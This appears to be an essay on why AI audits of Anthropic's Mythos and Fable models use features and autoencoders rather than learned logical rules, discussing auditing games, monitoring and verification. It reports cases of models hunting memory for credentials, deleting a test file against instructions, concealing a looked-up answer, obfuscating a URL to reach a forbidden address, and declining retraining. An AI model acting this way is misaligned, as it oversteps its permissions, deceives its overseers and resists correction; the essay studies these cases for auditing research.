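| Mythos Preview (April) | 1–15, 54–62, 67–83, 106–146 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | 1–14, 154–170 |
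| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | 1–14, 117–134 |

In the April pages, the word "circuit" appears only in the phrase "guilt/refusal circuit", which refers to a suspected mechanism in the network, not to logic gates. Each card is more than 200 pages long, so logical rules could appear elsewhere in the cards. Other developers may also work differently.

The April audit used some simple hand-written rules. For example, "Review this transcript if the feature's peak is in the top 1 per cent" is an if-then rule with one condition. The researchers also searched the training data for key phrases, which sometimes helped them find out why training had increased certain bad behaviours. The audit did not use rules learned from the model's behaviour or extracted from its weights.

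### Auditing games

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a real model should find. In an auditing game, the flaw is known because one group deliberately trains it into a model and asks others to discover it. In a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting known mistakes in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. In its Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic reused one technique from this work, having the model write parts of a conversation other than the assistant's.

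Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated audit in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the training data, which can give the answer away and which an outside auditor may not have.

A planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one, so success in a game does not guarantee success in a real audit. But a game would still be a fair test of extracted rules. One team could receive the rules and another the features, and the organisers would know which team was right.

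### A missing vocabulary

Anthropic describes its methods without explaining why they leave out learned rules. Any explanation is therefore partly inference, even if the facts behind it are well documented.

One explanation for the near absence of logical rules is that rule learners need predicates, which ordinary text does not supply. Differentiable ILP and logic explained networks, for example, both start from symbolic inputs, whereas a chatbot's transcript has no label for whether the model is being deceptive.

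However, auditors now have part of a vocabulary. Anthropic's researchers have features for deception, cheating and unsafe code, and vectors for caution and calm. Someone could give these to a logic explained network as concepts and train it to predict destructive actions. The result might look like this invented rule:

```
destructive ← relaxed ∧ ¬cautious
```

The steering experiments suggest why such a rule could mislead. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed and began searching another program's memory for them. When the researchers weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase encouraged misbehaviour and a larger one suppressed it. A single true/false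 atom such as "unsafe code" cannot represent this, so a rule learner would need several atoms for different levels of the feature.

The vocabulary also has gaps. In another session, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify the tests. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10 per cent of the tokens, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of graders. They suspect that their autoencoder was too small to have learned one. A rule learner can't use a predicate that nobody has found, so a lack of vocabulary remains a plausible obstacle even though auditors now have some predicates.

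### Logic that has to be there from the start

A designer has to choose logic gate networks or Transformer Programs before training, so an auditor who receives a finished transformer can't use either. This limitation particularly affects evaluators such as METR.

It explains less about a developer's own auditors. In June, Anthropic monitored the model through most of its later training and sometimes corrected problems it found. Developers could also build a more logical model. Performance is the likely reason they don't, since the gate network for translation scored below a small transformer that was itself far too weak to be useful. This is an inference from small experiments, and no developer has given it as the reason.

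The explanation also doesn't cover methods that start from a trained network. TREPAN took this approach in the 1990s, GLGExplainer does it for graph networks, and Li and colleagues converted small transformers into logic. The need to build logic in early therefore can't explain why rules extracted after training are absent.

### A difference of up to ten orders of magnitude

The largest logic gate network described earlier has 61 million gates, and the largest that Kresse and colleagues verified has 900. If a language model's weights were binary and each had its own place in a circuit, the circuit would need about eight gates per weight, as binary neural networks do. Real models use more precise weights, so this estimate is low.

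Anthropic has not disclosed how many weights Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* notes. The last row of the table therefore uses a hypothetical model with a trillion weights.

| Language model | Weights | Gates needed | Multiple of 61 million gates | Multiple of 900 gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 billion | 16 | 1.1 million |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 21 billion | 170 billion | 2,700 | 190 million |
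| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 8 trillion | 130,000 | 8.9 billion |

The hypothetical model is about five orders of magnitude larger than the largest trained gate network and about ten orders of magnitude larger than the largest verified one. Training a circuit directly might narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10, the best gate network matched a binary network with one twenty-ninth of the gates. If the same saving applied to language, which nobody has shown, the trillion-weight model would need about 280 billion gates, still about 4,500 times as many as the largest trained gate network.

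These calculations are a strong argument against converting or verifying a whole frontier model at present, but a much weaker one against writing rules for part of a model. Friedman and colleagues wrote rules for single features in GPT-2. Auditors don't examine the whole network either; the sparse autoencoder for Mythos Preview covered just one layer. So although size explains why audits contain no complete circuits, it doesn't explain the absence of rules about a few important features.

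### Questions that are hard to label

A logic explained network needs a class to explain, such as a bird species or a patient's recovery. According to the cards, auditors ask whether a model deceives its users, recognises tests or hides what it has done. A rule learner would struggle with these questions because whether a reply is deceptive, for example, depends on what the user knows, what the model has represented internally and what it left out.

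Auditors already turn many of these questions into labels, so the claim that audit questions can't be class labels is too strong. A judge model scores deception, and a grader marks whether each turn shows awareness of a test. In the experiments on destructive actions, the label is whether a continuation contains one. These labels are noisy, but ILP systems can learn from noisy labels.

Rarity is a more serious problem. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos Preview versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would contain, on average, less than one such case, so a rule learner would have almost nothing to learn from. Even rules with 99.9 per cent fidelity could miss every cover-up.

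Feature monitoring avoids part of this difficulty because it needs no examples of cover-ups. Researchers can find a feature for concealment using ordinary text, then look for transcripts where it is active. Features can also help explain known cases, and Anthropic used them to study two cover-ups from employees' coding sessions. In one, the model came across the answer to a question it had been told not to look up. It submitted that answer but widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features related to cheating became active after it saw the answer, but none had been active when it wrote the search that revealed it. This supports the view that the model found the answer by accident but concealed this deliberately.

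### Useful without being complete

Auditors may also prefer features and plain-language descriptions because these can show them where to look, even when they explain only a small part of the model. Auditors have used features to find suspicious transcripts among a large number of training runs, steering to identify a cause of destructive actions, and natural language autoencoders to improve results in an auditing game.

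Partial rules can also help. GLGExplainer's formula revealed that a graph network misclassified every training graph with three shapes, which test accuracy had not shown. But an auditor can trace a clue from a feature directly to a transcript and read it. A rule with several conditions usually needs interpretation first, and its conditions may be features with uncertain labels.

The evidence that these tools need fewer resources is weaker. A natural language autoencoder requires two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study and are trained with reinforcement learning. Barbiero and colleagues extracted their formulas in minutes, though from far smaller networks. Once trained, the autoencoder can describe any token in any transcript, while rules for a new question may require a new dataset and another round of learning. The autoencoder therefore probably needs fewer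 resources per question, but a fair comparison would need both methods to work on the same large model.

### Separate research communities

Habit could explain some of the absence. People who study language models may rarely read work on rule learning, and so may overlook methods that would help them. The April card's account of internal methods refers to research on activation verbalizers, emotion vectors and personality vectors, but to none of the rule learners covered here. This is only slight support, because system cards are not meant to survey the literature and this one reflects the habits of one company.

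There is also evidence of contact between the two fields. Friedman, Wettig and Chen moved from Transformer Programs to rules for attention features, using sparse autoencoders similar to those auditors use. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies verification to parts of ordinary networks. Counting references to rule learning in recent interpretability surveys would be a better test of how separate the fields are. Even a very low count would not show whether the separation caused the near absence of rules or resulted from it, since researchers have little reason to cite methods that don't work on their models. Separation between the fields is the least well supported of the six explanations.

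### The case for guarantees

Defenders of rule learning can reply that auditors accept evidence that is too weak. As the missing feature for graders shows, a feature's failure to activate does not prove that the model lacks the corresponding property. A proof about a gate network covers every possible input, and a reader can use a faithful set of rules to work out exactly what the model will predict. None of the tools in the system cards provides a comparable guarantee.

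The 2026 audits also show that these tools can fail or give conflicting results. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe to detect the model's awareness of being tested and compared its results with judgements based on the activation verbalizer. The probe was noisy, and the two methods agreed only weakly. Anthropic also tried to explain why later training had made the model cheat more often and overstep its instructions, but could not trace the changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. Auditors may therefore need to retest a feature on each new version of a model.

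Plain-language descriptions are easy to read but can be hard to verify. In one session with Mythos 5, an investigator asked whether the model would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, while the natural language autoencoder produced phrases about "weighing sabotage" and resisting an unjust shutdown. Nobody can yet tell whether those phrases were accurate. Anthropic cautions against treating them as the model's real position, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and the autoencoder may only have picked up that theme.

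Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data on risk and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold, although he thinks most of the decisions are good.

These criticisms of current audits are fair, but they don't show that logical rules would do better. A guarantee requires an exact statement of what the model must never do, and "does not deceive its users" has no exact statement. Language models can now help with formal proofs, and Anthropic reports that its November models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but that theorem already had an exact statement.

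Exact statements about behaviour are easy to write if they mention only the text of a command, but they can miss the command's purpose. In one session, Mythos 5 tried to reach a forbidden address with a command that split "https://" between two pieces of text. A proof that the model never writes a command containing "https://" would not have ruled out that command.
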